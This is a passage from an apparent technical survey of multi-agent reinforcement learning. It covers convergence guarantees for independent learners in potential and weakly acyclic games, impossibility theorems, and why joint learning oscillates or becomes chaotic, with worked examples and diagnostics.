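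These bounds are probably very pessimistic. In an experiment by Leonardos and colleagues, eight agents repeatedly chose among four locations. Each location gave higher rewards when more agents chose it, but if more than four gathered in one place, all rewards fell until the agents had spread out again. The agents learned to split evenly between the two best locations in all ten runs. Their step size was 0.0001, whereas the theorem allows only about $10^{-8}$. At 0.001, learning no longer converged consistently.

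### Faster updates and larger games

The plain gradient for a state is proportional to how often the agents visit it, so policies in rarely visited states change slowly. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, remove this factor. Each agent instead moves its policy in every state towards the actions with higher values, averaged over the other agents' current policies. The number of steps still grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, but the bound no longer depends explicitly on the number of states. They measure progress by the average, over $T$ steps, of the largest gain available to any agent:

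$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i\Big(\max_{\pi_i'}V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}^{t})-V_i(\pi^{t})\Big).$$

If this average is at most $\epsilon$, at least one of the $T$ joint policies is an $\epsilon$-equilibrium.

For games with too many states to list, Ding and colleagues let agents estimate values as weighted sums of features. The bound on the number of samples this version needs is proportional to $1/\epsilon^5$, so making $\epsilon$ ten times smaller multiplies the bound by 100,000. They also give a method that converges both in two-agent zero-sum games and in games with one shared reward, even if the agents don't know which kind they are playing.

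Fox and colleagues study natural policy gradient, which corrects for a different source of slow learning. If an agent derives its probabilities from stored scores through the Boltzmann formula, the ordinary gradient for an action's score contains the action's own probability, so rare actions learn slowly. The natural gradient cancels this factor, and the update becomes

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_i(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}A_i(s,a)\right),$$

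where the advantage $A_i(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the agent's average behaviour in that state. In a single-state game this is the batch rule for Boltzmann Q-learning without its exploration term. Its limits are therefore Nash equilibria, and the proof uses the plain potential without the entropy terms.

Fox and colleagues first show that the separate updates again equal one step on the potential, and then that the potential never falls. The proof needs a third part because an action with probability zero keeps probability zero under this update, so robots that always use opposite doors never change. Robots that start with some probability on both doors do not end up in that jam. Near it, the other door has a large advantage, so its probability would grow at every step and move the robots away from it.

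This result applies to the last joint policy, not only to some policy reached along the way, but it gives no convergence rate. It also requires a very small step size, at most about 0.000002 for two agents with two actions each and $\gamma=0.9$. Much larger steps can produce chaos even in potential games. In Fox and colleagues' routing and congestion experiments, natural gradients converged faster than plain ones. The joint policy that the agents converge to still depends on their starting policies.

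### Learning the values during play

An exact gradient depends on the other agents' policies and the transition probabilities, which an independent learner does not know. The exact results therefore assume an oracle that gives each agent its gradient or its action values. In the sampled version by Leonardos and colleagues, an agent instead estimates its gradient from its own actions and rewards. This makes it too strong to say that gradient methods need such an oracle or communication between the agents, as Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games*. But agents in the sampled version must still keep their policies fixed over the same episodes, restart together and update at the same time.

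The agents in Maheshwari and colleagues' method learn from one continuous run of play. Each agent observes the state, its own action and its own reward, and keeps a value estimate for each of its actions in each state. After a visit to state $s$ it updates the estimate for the action it took, and then moves its policy a short way towards the action that now looks best:

$$\pi_i(s)\leftarrow(1-\beta_i)\,\pi_i(s)+\beta_i\,b_i(s).$$

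Here $b_i(s)$ always plays the action with the highest estimated value. The agent also takes some random actions so that it keeps learning about every action. The policy step $\beta_i$ shrinks faster than the learning rate for the values, so the estimates eventually track the current joint policy closely. From then on, the slow policy updates raise the potential.

The joint policy approaches the set of Nash equilibria with probability 1, but it could keep drifting within that set if the equilibria form a continuum. The agents need not know that other agents exist, and their step sizes can differ but must all shrink at suitable rates. Maheshwari and colleagues do not bound how long convergence takes.

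### Freezing policies for a while

Agents can also keep their policies completely fixed while they estimate values. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, divide time into exploration phases. In each phase, agent $i$ follows these steps:

1. It follows a fixed deterministic baseline policy, but with a small probability $\rho_i$ it takes a random action instead.
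2. It runs ordinary Q-learning with shrinking learning rates, starting afresh in every phase.
3. At the end of the phase it lists the policies whose estimated values are within a tolerance $\delta_i$ of the best in every state.
4. If its baseline policy is on the list, the agent keeps it. Otherwise it keeps it with probability $\lambda_i$, called inertia, and switches to a random policy from the list with probability $1-\lambda_i$.

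Every policy stays fixed during a phase, so each agent faces a stationary problem and Watkins and Dayan's theorem applies. If the phase is long enough, each agent's estimates will, with high probability, come as close to the true values as necessary.

Inertia keeps the agents from always changing in step. When two robots are at opposite doors, each does best to switch, so without inertia they would swap doors after every phase. With $\lambda=0.5$, there is a 50% chance after each phase that exactly one of them switches, and the chance that they are still mismatched after ten phases is about 0.1%. The robots could also take turns to switch, but they would have to agree on an order first.

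The method works in weakly acyclic games. A game with several states is weakly acyclic if, from every deterministic joint policy, some sequence of best responses by one agent at a time leads to a deterministic equilibrium. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (2021) describes these as games in which best responses cannot trap the agents in a cycle. All Markov potential games with finitely many states and actions are weakly acyclic. If the phases are long enough, the agents are at an equilibrium in any late phase with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. If the phases also lengthen fast enough, the agents settle on one equilibrium with probability 1.

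Arslan and Yüksel extend the result to games in which agents may need to pass through responses that improve on their current one but are not the best available. In each phase, each agent compares its baseline with one randomly chosen alternative. This requires a second table of estimates, but it lets agents escape some cycles of best responses.

The tolerance $\delta_i$ must be smaller than the smallest non-zero difference between the values of two actions, taken over all deterministic policies of the other agents. In the door game where a match pays 10 on the left and 4 on the right, this difference is 4. An agent that does not know the game cannot calculate this difference or the necessary phase length in advance.

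### Phases without a shared clock

Arslan and Yüksel's agents must also start and end their phases together. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) lets each agent choose its own phase lengths. B may then switch doors during A's phase, so A's estimates combine experience from before and after the switch.

Shrinking learning rates make this worse because they give so much weight to outdated experience. Yongacoglu and colleagues therefore use constant learning rates, which let an agent quickly discount experience of a policy that its partner no longer uses. Inertia also helps by creating periods when no agent changes policy, so that all estimates can adjust to the current policies.

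Suitable parameters make the probability that the agents are at an equilibrium as close to 1 as desired. Some coordination remains, because every phase must last at least $T$ rounds and at most $RT$, for a fixed ratio $R$. Without the upper limit, an agent with short phases could change its policy so often that an agent with long phases never learned anything accurate.

### Reaching the best joint policy

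Agents that reach an equilibrium this way may still be stuck at a poor one, such as the narrow door. In *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2019) add aspirations to the exploration phases so that agents can find the best joint policy.

At the end of each phase, an agent adds up the estimated values of its baseline policy over all states. If this score is no more than a small tolerance below its best score from the last $W$ phases, the agent usually responds as before and picks a random policy only with a small probability $\gamma_i$ (not the discount factor). Otherwise, it picks a random policy with a much larger probability $\kappa_i$.

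Two robots that have settled at the narrow door earn 4. If one of them tries the wide door, the table jams and both robots' scores fall. Both then explore more, and eventually they meet at the wide door and earn 10. After that, a phase at the narrow door counts as a disappointment for as long as either robot remembers the higher score. The memory must be limited because a noisy estimate can produce a score that no policy could achieve, and an agent that never forgot such a score would never be satisfied.

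The proof covers common interest games, in which some joint policies are best for every agent at once and every agent strictly prefers them to all the others. Yongacoglu and colleagues first analyse idealised agents that know whether their joint policy is optimal. In the long run, the share of phases these agents spend at a suboptimal joint policy is at most

$$\frac{\sum_i\gamma_i}{\sum_i\gamma_i+\prod_i(\kappa_i/|\Pi_i|)},$$

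where $|\Pi_i|$ is the number of deterministic policies agent $i$ has. For two robots with two policies each, $\kappa=0.2$ and $\gamma_i=0.0001$, the limit is 2%. Real agents behave almost like the idealised ones if their phases and memories are long enough, so they too are at a best joint policy with a probability as close to 1 as desired. If a designer can set fixed aspiration levels that only the best joint policies satisfy, the agents settle on one of them with probability 1.

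The search can take an extremely long time. With two actions in each of ten states, each robot has 1,024 deterministic policies. If only one joint policy is best and $\kappa=0.2$, the chance that both robots jump to it at random after a given phase is about one in 26 million. Best responses may shorten the search, but the proof does not rely on them.

The table compares the results. All of them assume that every agent observes the full state.

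| Method | Class of game | What an agent needs besides the state | Synchronisation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | Markov potential | Exact gradient, or own actions and rewards | Simultaneous updates; shared episodes if sampled | $\epsilon$-equilibrium at some step |
| Ding and colleagues | Markov potential | Averaged action values, or sampled episodes | Simultaneous updates | $\epsilon$-equilibrium at some step |
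| Fox and colleagues | Markov potential | Exact advantages | Simultaneous updates | Last policy tends to an equilibrium |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | Markov potential | Own actions and rewards | No shared phases; suitable step sizes | Approaches the set of equilibria |
| Arslan and Yüksel | Weakly acyclic | Own actions and rewards | Shared phases | Deterministic equilibrium |
| Yongacoglu and colleagues (2023) | Weakly acyclic | Own actions and rewards | Phase lengths within a fixed ratio | Deterministic equilibrium, with high probability |
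| Yongacoglu and colleagues (2019) | Common interest | Own actions and rewards | Shared phases | Best joint policy, with high probability |

Only the last method guarantees a good equilibrium. Yongacoglu and colleagues (2023) suggest that constant learning rates could let it work without shared phases too. Chasparis's 2025 proof for weakly acyclic games doesn't require phases and allows for noisy rewards, but covers only single-state games.

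### Limits on what any rule can achieve

Two impossibility theorems show why these guarantees depend on restricting the class of games. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning rule uncoupled if the way an agent changes its policy does not depend on the other agents' reward functions. Independent learners are uncoupled because they do not know those functions. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no uncoupled rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. The theorem applies to rules under which policies change smoothly and deterministically, based only on the current joint policy.

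For example, suppose agents A, B and C have two actions each, and their only equilibrium has all three choosing at random with certain probabilities. Suppose the rewards of B and C then change slightly, so that the equilibrium shifts only in A's probability. A's rewards are unchanged, so an uncoupled A follows the same rule of motion in both games. A's probability must stay constant at the new equilibrium, so it also stays constant at that point in the original game. Repeating this for other small changes shows that, near the original equilibrium, A's probability has no direct effect on how fast it changes. The same is true of B and C.

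The matrix of the linearised equations therefore has only zeros on its diagonal, so its three eigenvalues add up to zero. At least one of them is real. If that eigenvalue is zero, linearisation does not determine stability. Otherwise, some eigenvalue has a positive real part, and small deviations from the equilibrium grow.

This conclusion does not apply to Boltzmann learners with a fixed exploration rate, because their resting point is a quantal response equilibrium rather than a Nash equilibrium. The exploration term causes this shift and also makes each agent's preference decay, which produces the negative diagonal entries.

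Convergence can also be proved for some agents that combine randomness with memory. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006), agents in a repeated single-state game remember the last two rounds. An agent repeats its action if no agent changed its action between those rounds and its own action was a best response. Otherwise it picks an action at random. Play stops changing only at an equilibrium in which each agent plays a single action, and if the game has such an equilibrium, the agents reach one with probability 1. Unlike independent learners, these agents must see one another's actions and know their own reward functions. Arslan and Yüksel's phases also combine random switching with memory, in the form of value estimates, but they apply to a narrower class of games.

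The second theorem applies even to rules that use every agent's rewards. In *An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) prove that in some games no continuous rule converges to Nash equilibria from every starting point. Convergence here requires that the agents do not keep returning to any joint policy that is not an equilibrium, even under arbitrarily small disturbances. The proof uses a game whose equilibria form a closed loop. The space of all joint policies has no holes, and a continuous motion that drew the whole space into the loop would have to create a hole, which is impossible.

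That game depends on exact ties between rewards, which almost all games lack. For games without ties, the theorem does not rule out convergence to exact equilibria, although Milionis and colleagues conjecture that no practically computable rule converges in all such games. They also show that, for a set of games with positive volume, no rule always converges to sufficiently accurate approximate equilibria, so ties are not the only obstacle.

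Agents can achieve more if the goal is a correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over joint actions such that, when a joint action is drawn and each agent learns only its own part, no agent gains by deviating. In the door game, the agents play a correlated equilibrium if they always use the same door, left half the time and right half the time. In earlier work, Hart and Mas-Colell gave an uncoupled rule under which an agent switches to another action with a probability proportional to how much more it would have earned by playing that action in place of its current one. When agents follow this rule in any single-state game, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. Their behaviour may still keep changing, as with robots that go left on odd days and right on even days.

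## Why joint behaviour oscillates or becomes chaotic

Proofs that independent learners converge usually require accurate value estimates, small steps, and either a potential function or enough exploration to damp the motion of the joint policy. If one is missing, the joint policy may keep changing throughout training. Lagging estimates, undamped motion and oversized steps can produce similar swings in reward but require different remedies.

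### Value estimates that lag behind

Goll and colleagues studied two independent Boltzmann Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with these rewards (A's first):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both agents would earn more if both cooperated. If the partner cooperates with probability $x$, defecting earns $1+x$ more on average than cooperating. At $T=1$, a quantal response equilibrium in which both agents cooperate with probability $x$ must therefore satisfy $x=1/(1+e^{1+x})$, which gives $x\approx0.227$. The smooth equation converges to this point within a few hundred steps.

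Ordinary Q-learning has the same resting point but may never reach it. Goll and colleagues' corrected equation keeps the factor $\pi_i(a)$ that the smooth equation leaves out:

$$Q_i(a)\leftarrow Q_i(a)+\alpha\,\pi_i(a)\Big[r_i(a)+\gamma\max_b Q_i(b)-Q_i(a)\Big].$$

If an agent plays an action once in a thousand rounds, its estimate for that action changes a thousand times more slowly than it would under the smooth equation.

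Goll and colleagues ran the actual algorithm with $\alpha=0.01$, $\gamma=0.8$ and estimates centred on zero. In one run the agents started with cooperation probabilities of 50% and 48%. Their policies seemed to settle within a few hundred steps, but after about 70,000 steps they began to oscillate and continued to do so indefinitely. In another run the agents started at 90% and 70% and soon cooperated almost all the time. This lasted for about two million steps before their policies also began to oscillate. Both settled periods were metastable phases, in which behaviour looks stable for a long time but is not at an equilibrium and eventually changes. An experimenter who stopped the second run after a million steps would have concluded that the agents had learned to cooperate.

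In the first run, agent A started at 50% and agent B at 48%. Defection yields more reward, so both cooperate less and less, and B is the first to stop almost completely. Against a partner that always defects, A's true discounted values are 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so A settles at 27% cooperation. Against A at that level, B's true values are about 9.1 and 10.4, so with accurate estimates B would cooperate about 22% of the time. But B hardly ever cooperates, so its estimate for cooperation stays far too low. Both policies look settled while that estimate slowly rises.

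Once the estimate has caught up, B cooperates more, and both of A's true values rise. A defects more often than it cooperates, so its estimate for defection rises first, and A almost stops cooperating. B's true values then fall. B updates its estimate for defection more often, so that estimate falls first and B cooperates even more. The agents have swapped roles, and the process repeats with a shorter period.

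The discount factor makes this lag more harmful. If A's reward rises permanently by 1 per round, the true values of cooperating and defecting both rise by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 5 at $\gamma=0.8$. Yet the true difference between them always lies between 1 and 2. If A's estimate of one value adjusts to a large change before the other does, the error in the estimated difference can exceed the true difference that should guide A's choice.

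At $T=1$, the resting point is stable up to a discount factor $\gamma$ of about 0.75, and policies near it spiral inwards. Above this value, they spiral outwards until they reach a limit cycle, a closed loop that attracts nearby paths. This change is a supercritical Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. In the deterministic equation, agents with exactly equal policies and estimates still converge above this value, but any difference between them leads to the cycle. With $\gamma=0$, the simulated learners approached the resting point whatever their initial estimates.

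How long a metastable phase lasts depends on how often the agents try the neglected action. Suppose both agents start at 90% cooperation with $\gamma=0.8$. Their estimates for cooperation rise to about 15, while their estimates for defection stay near $-0.7$. At $T=1$, each agent then defects about once in 6.5 million rounds. Each defection raises the agent's estimate for defection by only about 0.18, although it also makes the next defection more likely. In one place, Goll and colleagues say the deterministic equation reaches its resting point after 40 million steps, and in another, after four billion. Solving the equation gives roughly 40 million, so the smaller figure is correct.

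High initial estimates prevent these phases. When Goll and colleagues started all estimates near 25, the largest discounted total reward the game allows, every action earned less than its estimate, so the agents kept switching between actions. Neither estimate fell far behind the other at the start, but the agents still ended up oscillating at $\gamma=0.8$.

Frequency-adjusted learning removes the lag, and batch learning reduces it. For batch learning, Geng and colleagues replace $\pi_i(a)$ with the probability that action $a$ occurs at least once in a batch. If an agent plays one action 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, ordinary Q-learning updates the first 99 times as often. With batches of 100 rounds, the ratio falls to about 1.6.

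### Motion without damping

Accurate estimates do not guarantee convergence either. In the two-robot games, exploration shrinks any region of starting policies during learning, which rules out closed cycles. Without exploration, the region's area stays constant. Geng and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for actor–critic learners with any number of agents, actions and states. These learners' value estimates stay accurate, so the result does not depend on lag.

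Take a region $U_0$ of starting policies, in log-odds coordinates $z$, and let $U_t$ be the region that these policies have reached at time $t$. Without exploration,

$$\int_{U_t}w(z)\,dz=\int_{U_0}w(z)\,dz,\qquad w(z)=\det\big(I-\gamma P(z)\big),$$

where $P(z)$ is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the joint policy. In a game with one state, $w$ is constant, so the region keeps its ordinary volume. With $K$ states, $w$ always lies between $(1-\gamma)^K$ and $(1+\gamma)^K$. For two states and $\gamma=0.95$, the ordinary volume can therefore shrink by a factor of at most about 1,500, however long learning continues.

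If a resting point attracted every nearby policy, a region around it would eventually shrink to nothing. The theorem therefore rules out such a point where every action has nonzero probability. Agents can still converge to deterministic policies, which are infinitely far away in log-odds coordinates. So robots in the door game can agree on a door without exploring, unless they start exactly balanced between the two outcomes.

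The robots cannot settle if their interests conflict. Suppose again that A earns 1 when the robots match and B earns 1 when they do not. If A goes left with probability $p$ and B with probability $q$, the smooth motion without exploration keeps the product $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ constant. This product is highest, at 0.0625, when $p=q=0.5$. Robots that start at $p=0.9$ and $q=0.5$ have a product of 0.0225, so they circle that point forever on the same closed curve.

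A single conserved quantity confines the joint policy of two robots with two actions each to closed loops, but leaves more dimensions to move in when agents have more actions or states. The classic demonstration, *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002), uses two reinforcement learners playing rock–paper–scissors. Each player has two independent probabilities to adjust, so the joint policy moves in four dimensions. In the zero-sum version with perfect memory, its path can be chaotic even though its distance from the equilibrium stays constant, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another.

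Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, point out that the chaotic learning paths they study repeatedly return almost exactly to their starting points. Although this chaos makes behaviour unpredictable, the players' long-run average rewards equal their equilibrium values. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, found that in randomly generated games with many actions, stable learning becomes rarer as the number of players increases.

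Geng and colleagues observed a path from regular motion to chaos in a two-state version of Matching Pennies, the game in which one agent wants to match and the other does not. The agents swap these roles between states, and the game changes state whenever the first agent plays heads. Without exploration, the outcome depended on the discount factor:

- At $\gamma=0$, the agents ignored future states, and their policies followed a separate closed loop in each state.
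- At $\gamma=0.5$, future rewards linked the two loops and the paths became more intricate, but simulations still followed the theoretical paths closely.
- At $\gamma=0.95$, simulations followed the theory at first and then separated from it. In the theoretical equations, changing each initial probability by only 0.001 eventually led to a very different path.

The largest Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast neighbouring paths separate, stayed near zero over much of the range of discount factors and became positive at the high end.

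An exploration rate of $T=0.1$ made the exponent negative at every discount factor tested. At $\gamma=0.95$, paths from ten random starting policies spiralled in to the coin tosses. A small policy change near the coin tosses does not alter the value of being in either state, so the eigenvalues of the reward feedback are $\pm i/2$, as in the one-state game. Their real part is zero, so any positive $T$ makes the coin tosses locally stable, although paths from distant starting points are not guaranteed to reach them.

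Exploration does not always prevent cycles or chaos. In *Coupled Replicator Equations* (2003), Sato and Crutchfield showed that learners whose memory of past rewards decays can still follow limit cycles or move chaotically. This decay has the same effect on preferences as the exploration term. Memory decay generally shrinks the space of possible long-run behaviour, but not necessarily to a single point.

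### Exploration that helps agents cooperate

Exploration can also remove a poor resting point, as Geng and colleagues show in a Prisoner's Dilemma with environmental feedback. The environment is either prosperous or degraded. When it is prosperous, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 5, so each agent gets 4 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If either agent defects, the environment becomes degraded. Both agents then get 0 until it recovers, which has a 5% chance of happening each round.

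At $\gamma=0.9$, this risk can outweigh the immediate gain from defecting. If each agent cooperates with probability $x$ in the prosperous state, cooperating is worth more than defecting by

$$\Delta(x)=-1+\frac{2.483\,x^2}{0.7207-0.6207\,x^2}.$$

The $-1$ is the payoff an agent gives up by cooperating, and the fraction is the discounted value of a better chance of staying in the prosperous state. Cooperation becomes the better choice once $x$ exceeds about 48%. A quantal response equilibrium must satisfy $\Delta(x)=T\ln[x/(1-x)]$. The table gives the stable solutions for the four exploration rates at which Geng and colleagues plotted the dynamics.

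| $T$ | Stable probabilities of cooperating |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% or nearly 100% |
| 1.5 | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 52% or nearly 100% |
| 5.5 | 51% |

At an exploration rate of $T=0.5$, agents that start with a strong preference for defecting keep defecting. More exploration pushes them towards cooperating 50% of the time, which takes them past the 48% threshold above which each has an incentive to cooperate. The defecting equilibrium disappears at about $T=0.9$. From there to about $T=1.95$, the agents reach strong cooperation wherever they start. Above $T=1.95$, a second, nearly random equilibrium appears, and above about $T=4.7$ it is the only one left.

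In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, agents that choose almost at random learn to hunt hare. In both games, exploration favours the action that yields the higher reward when agents choose each action with nearly equal probability. In this Prisoner's Dilemma that action is cooperation, but only because the agents give enough weight to future rewards and the environment responds to their actions.

### Steps that are too large

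Agents can also overshoot in potential games. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) analyses two drivers who choose between two identical roads. Each driver's cost is 0.5 if they take different roads and 1 if they take the same road. This is a congestion game, a type of potential game in which the cost of a resource depends on how many agents use it. If the drivers switched roads one at a time, they would quickly end up on different roads.

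In the multiplicative-weights method, each driver multiplies the probability of each road by a factor that shrinks with its cost, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. In the exponential version,

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a)\propto\pi_i(a)\,e^{-\eta c_i(a)},$$

where $c_i(a)$ is the expected cost of road $a$ and $\eta$ is the step size. This has the same form as the natural policy gradient. If both drivers take the left road with probability $x$, each update multiplies the odds of left by $e^{\eta(1-2x)/2}$. At $x=0.4$ the left road is cheaper on average, so both drivers shift towards it. With $\eta=10$, this multiplies the odds by $e\approx2.72$, and both end up at 64%. The left road is now the more expensive one, and both shift back too far.

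The table shows the probability of taking the left road after each update. In the last column, A starts at 40% and B at 41%.

| Update | $\eta=1$, equal starts | $\eta=10$, equal starts | $\eta=10$, unequal starts (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0%, 41.0% |
| 1 | 42.4% | 64.4% | 62.1%, 65.4% |
| 2 | 44.3% | 30.0% | 26.0%, 36.0% |
| 3 | 45.7% | 76.0% | 58.8%, 86.1% |
| 4 | 46.8% | 19.0% | 3.7%, 71.9% |
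| 5 | 47.6% | 83.9% | 0.4%, 99.6% |

If the drivers start with the same probability of choosing a given road, small steps take them gradually to 50%. With $\eta=10$, they end up alternating together between about 14.5% and 85.5%. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that this happens from almost every start where the drivers' probabilities are equal. Near 50%, each update multiplies the deviation in log-odds by $1-\eta/4$, so when $\eta$ exceeds 8 the drivers overshoot by more each time. On the cycle they choose the same road about 75% of the time. Their average cost is 0.88, compared with 0.75 if they tossed coins and 0.5 if they took separate roads.

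The proof covers drivers with the same starting policy and learning rate, and in this game the cycle depends on both being the same. Near the cycle, each update multiplies a small difference between the drivers' log-odds by about 2.2. In the last column, the drivers start one percentage point apart, and their large steps magnify this difference until they take separate roads after five updates, which is the best outcome.

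Equal drivers can behave chaotically if the roads have different travel times for the same traffic. Palaiopanos and colleagues make one road take 1.4 times as long as the other and use a very large step size. They find a cycle of length three, which implies cycles of every length by a theorem of Li and Yorke. The theorem also implies that uncountably many starting policies lead to paths that never settle into a cycle. Pairs of these paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate again.

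The effect of the step size depends on the form of the update. The linear version of multiplicative weights uses the factor $1-\epsilon c_i(a)$ for each road, while the exponential version uses $(1-\epsilon)^{c_i(a)}$, which is the same as $e^{-\eta c_i(a)}$ with $\eta=-\ln(1-\epsilon)$. The two versions are almost identical when $\epsilon$ is small. But Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that the linear version lowers the expected potential at every step until it reaches a resting point, for any $\epsilon$ that keeps all factors positive. At the value of $\epsilon$ that corresponds to $\eta=10$, it moves equal drivers from 40% to almost exactly 50% in one update, which is an equilibrium but still worse than taking separate roads.

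### Overshooting in a large population

A population with many drivers does not escape the cycle so easily. Bielawski and colleagues model an infinite population in which no single driver affects the traffic. Drivers belong to types with different learning rates and starting policies. If $\bar{x}$ is the share of the whole population on the first road and $b$ its equilibrium share, type $i$ updates its own share on that road by

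$$x_i^{\text{new}}=\frac{x_i}{x_i+(1-x_i)\,e^{a_i(\bar{x}-b)}},$$

where $a_i$ is the type's learning rate. Every type responds to the same total traffic, so they all shift away from a crowded road at once. Differences between types do not stop this, because the shares only have to balance in total.

Bielawski and colleagues prove that the population converges when all types learn slowly enough. It behaves chaotically when all types learn fast enough and the roads have different costs. They also simulated 999 types with widely varying learning rates and starting policies, in a game with an equilibrium share of 30%. The types were still changing their choices erratically after 20,000 rounds.

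Even then, the long-run average share on each road converges to its equilibrium value. Each update changes a type's log-odds by $-a_i(\bar{x}-b)$. If traffic were above its equilibrium level on average, these changes would add up and eventually drive everyone off the road, so the deviations must cancel over time.

Fluctuations raise the total cost even when average traffic matches the equilibrium. Suppose 30% of drivers use a road at equilibrium, but the actual share alternates between 10% and 50%. The average is still 30%, yet the total cost is about 19% higher than at equilibrium, because crowding harms more drivers when more of them are on the road. In general, the excess cost is proportional to the average squared deviation from the equilibrium share. In the zero-sum chaos that Sato and colleagues found, by contrast, average rewards stay at their equilibrium values.

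The model is simpler than independent reinforcement learning in that each type knows the cost of both roads after every round. A Q-learner that observes only the cost of the road it took would also be slow to update its value estimate for a road it rarely takes.

### Telling the causes apart in a training log

A reward curve alone rarely shows why agents oscillate, so it is useful to also log each agent's policy, all its value estimates and how often it has updated each estimate. Goll and colleagues recommend checking every changing quantity, because only a few may show the slow drift that indicates a metastable phase. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the warning sign is that the value estimate for a rarely chosen action keeps rising while the policies look constant.

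Rerunning the training with one setting changed provides stronger evidence. The examples above suggest these patterns:

| | Lagging estimates | No damping | Steps too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of one swing | Many updates, sometimes with long plateaus | Many updates | Often only a few updates |
| Halve all learning rates | Similar swings at half the speed | Similar swings at half the speed | Swings shrink or stop |
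| Update all actions equally often | Swings stop | Little effect | Little effect |

Halving the learning rates does not remove lag, because it slows both estimates by the same factor and the agent still updates its estimate for the frequent action far more often than its estimate for the rare one. It also doubles the length of a metastable phase, so a run of the original length may look more stable only because it ends before the phase does.

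Changing the starting policies helps to identify undamped motion, because the size of an undamped loop depends on where the agents start. In Matching Pennies without exploration, robots that start closer to 50/50 play follow a smaller loop, but in Goll and colleagues' game, unequal agents eventually reach the same limit cycle from different starts. If adding a little exploration makes the swings die out, this also suggests that damping was missing, although exploration may also move the resting point.

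The causes can also occur together. In the two-state game that Barfuss and colleagues studied, large steps kept learners circling even though they explored. Their swings could last many updates, so duration alone is not a reliable test. If smaller steps stop the swings, the step size was at least part of the cause.

Chaos is harder to establish because random exploration and sampled rewards also make runs diverge. One test is to repeat a run with the same random numbers and a tiny change in the initial policies. If the two runs separate at a roughly exponential rate before the difference becomes large, the learning dynamics are probably amplifying it. However, the tiny change can also cause an agent to choose a different discrete action from the same random number, and that one action can make the runs diverge, so the test needs many repetitions.

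Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply dynamical systems tools to the parameters of individual learners. They keep the noise from exploration, the environment and sampled gradients in their analysis instead of averaging it away. Because this noise prevents a learner from settling at an exact point or repeating an exact cycle, a resting point or cycle has to mean a region or pattern to which the parameters keep returning.

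Comparing algorithms can show whether the game itself produces a cycle. *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (2026) studies agents that compete by choosing positions on a line. It reports persistent oscillations among three independent Q-learners and similar cycles under gradient ascent, so the cycles are not specific to Q-learning. Across 75 trials, the Q-learners' positions after 4,000 steps were widely scattered, partly because the trials had stopped at different points in their oscillations.

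## How the number of agents and the network between them affect stability

Learning can become chaotic with only two agents, as it does in rock–paper–scissors. Whether adding agents makes learning less stable depends on how strongly the other agents affect each agent's rewards, and on how large those rewards are relative to the exploration rate $T$.

### Random games with more players

Sanders and colleagues studied the effect of the number of players by generating random games. Each of $n$ players has $m$ actions, and each player's reward for every combination of actions is drawn from a normal distribution. The rewards then stay fixed while the players learn. For any combination, the rewards of two players have correlation $\Gamma/(n-1)$, so the parameter $\Gamma$ sets how closely their interests align. At $\Gamma=-1$ the players' rewards add up to zero, at $\Gamma=0$ they are uncorrelated,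 and at $\Gamma=n-1$ all players receive the same reward.

The players learn by experience-weighted attraction, a model from behavioural economics. With small steps, the version used here becomes the smooth Q-learning equation. The ratio of the rate at which players forget old rewards to their "intensity of choice" corresponds to $T$. Sanders and colleagues expected that the noise of learning from sampled rewards would make convergence even rarer.

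They measure $T$ relative to how much the average rewards of a player's actions typically differ when everyone else chooses uniformly at random. On this scale, they derived a stability threshold for games with unrelated rewards and very many actions:

$$T=\sqrt{e\,(n-1)}.$$

The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 3.3 for five and 4.9 for ten. Learning has a single stable resting point above the threshold, but Sanders and colleagues mostly found cycles and chaos below it in competitive games. In examples with $\Gamma=-0.5$ and three players who each had 20 actions, policies settled when $T=2$, followed a cycle when $T=0.76$ and became chaotic when $T=0.74$. When $T=0.2$, the probability of a single action could vary by a factor of $10^{20}$ over time.

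Sanders and colleagues also simulated games with two to five players, using 500 random starts for each setting. As they added players, learning failed to converge reliably across a wider range of settings. Memory limited the size of these games, since ten players with ten actions each would need a table of 100 billion rewards. The five-player games had only four actions per player, and learning in them converged at somewhat lower exploration rates than the theory predicts.

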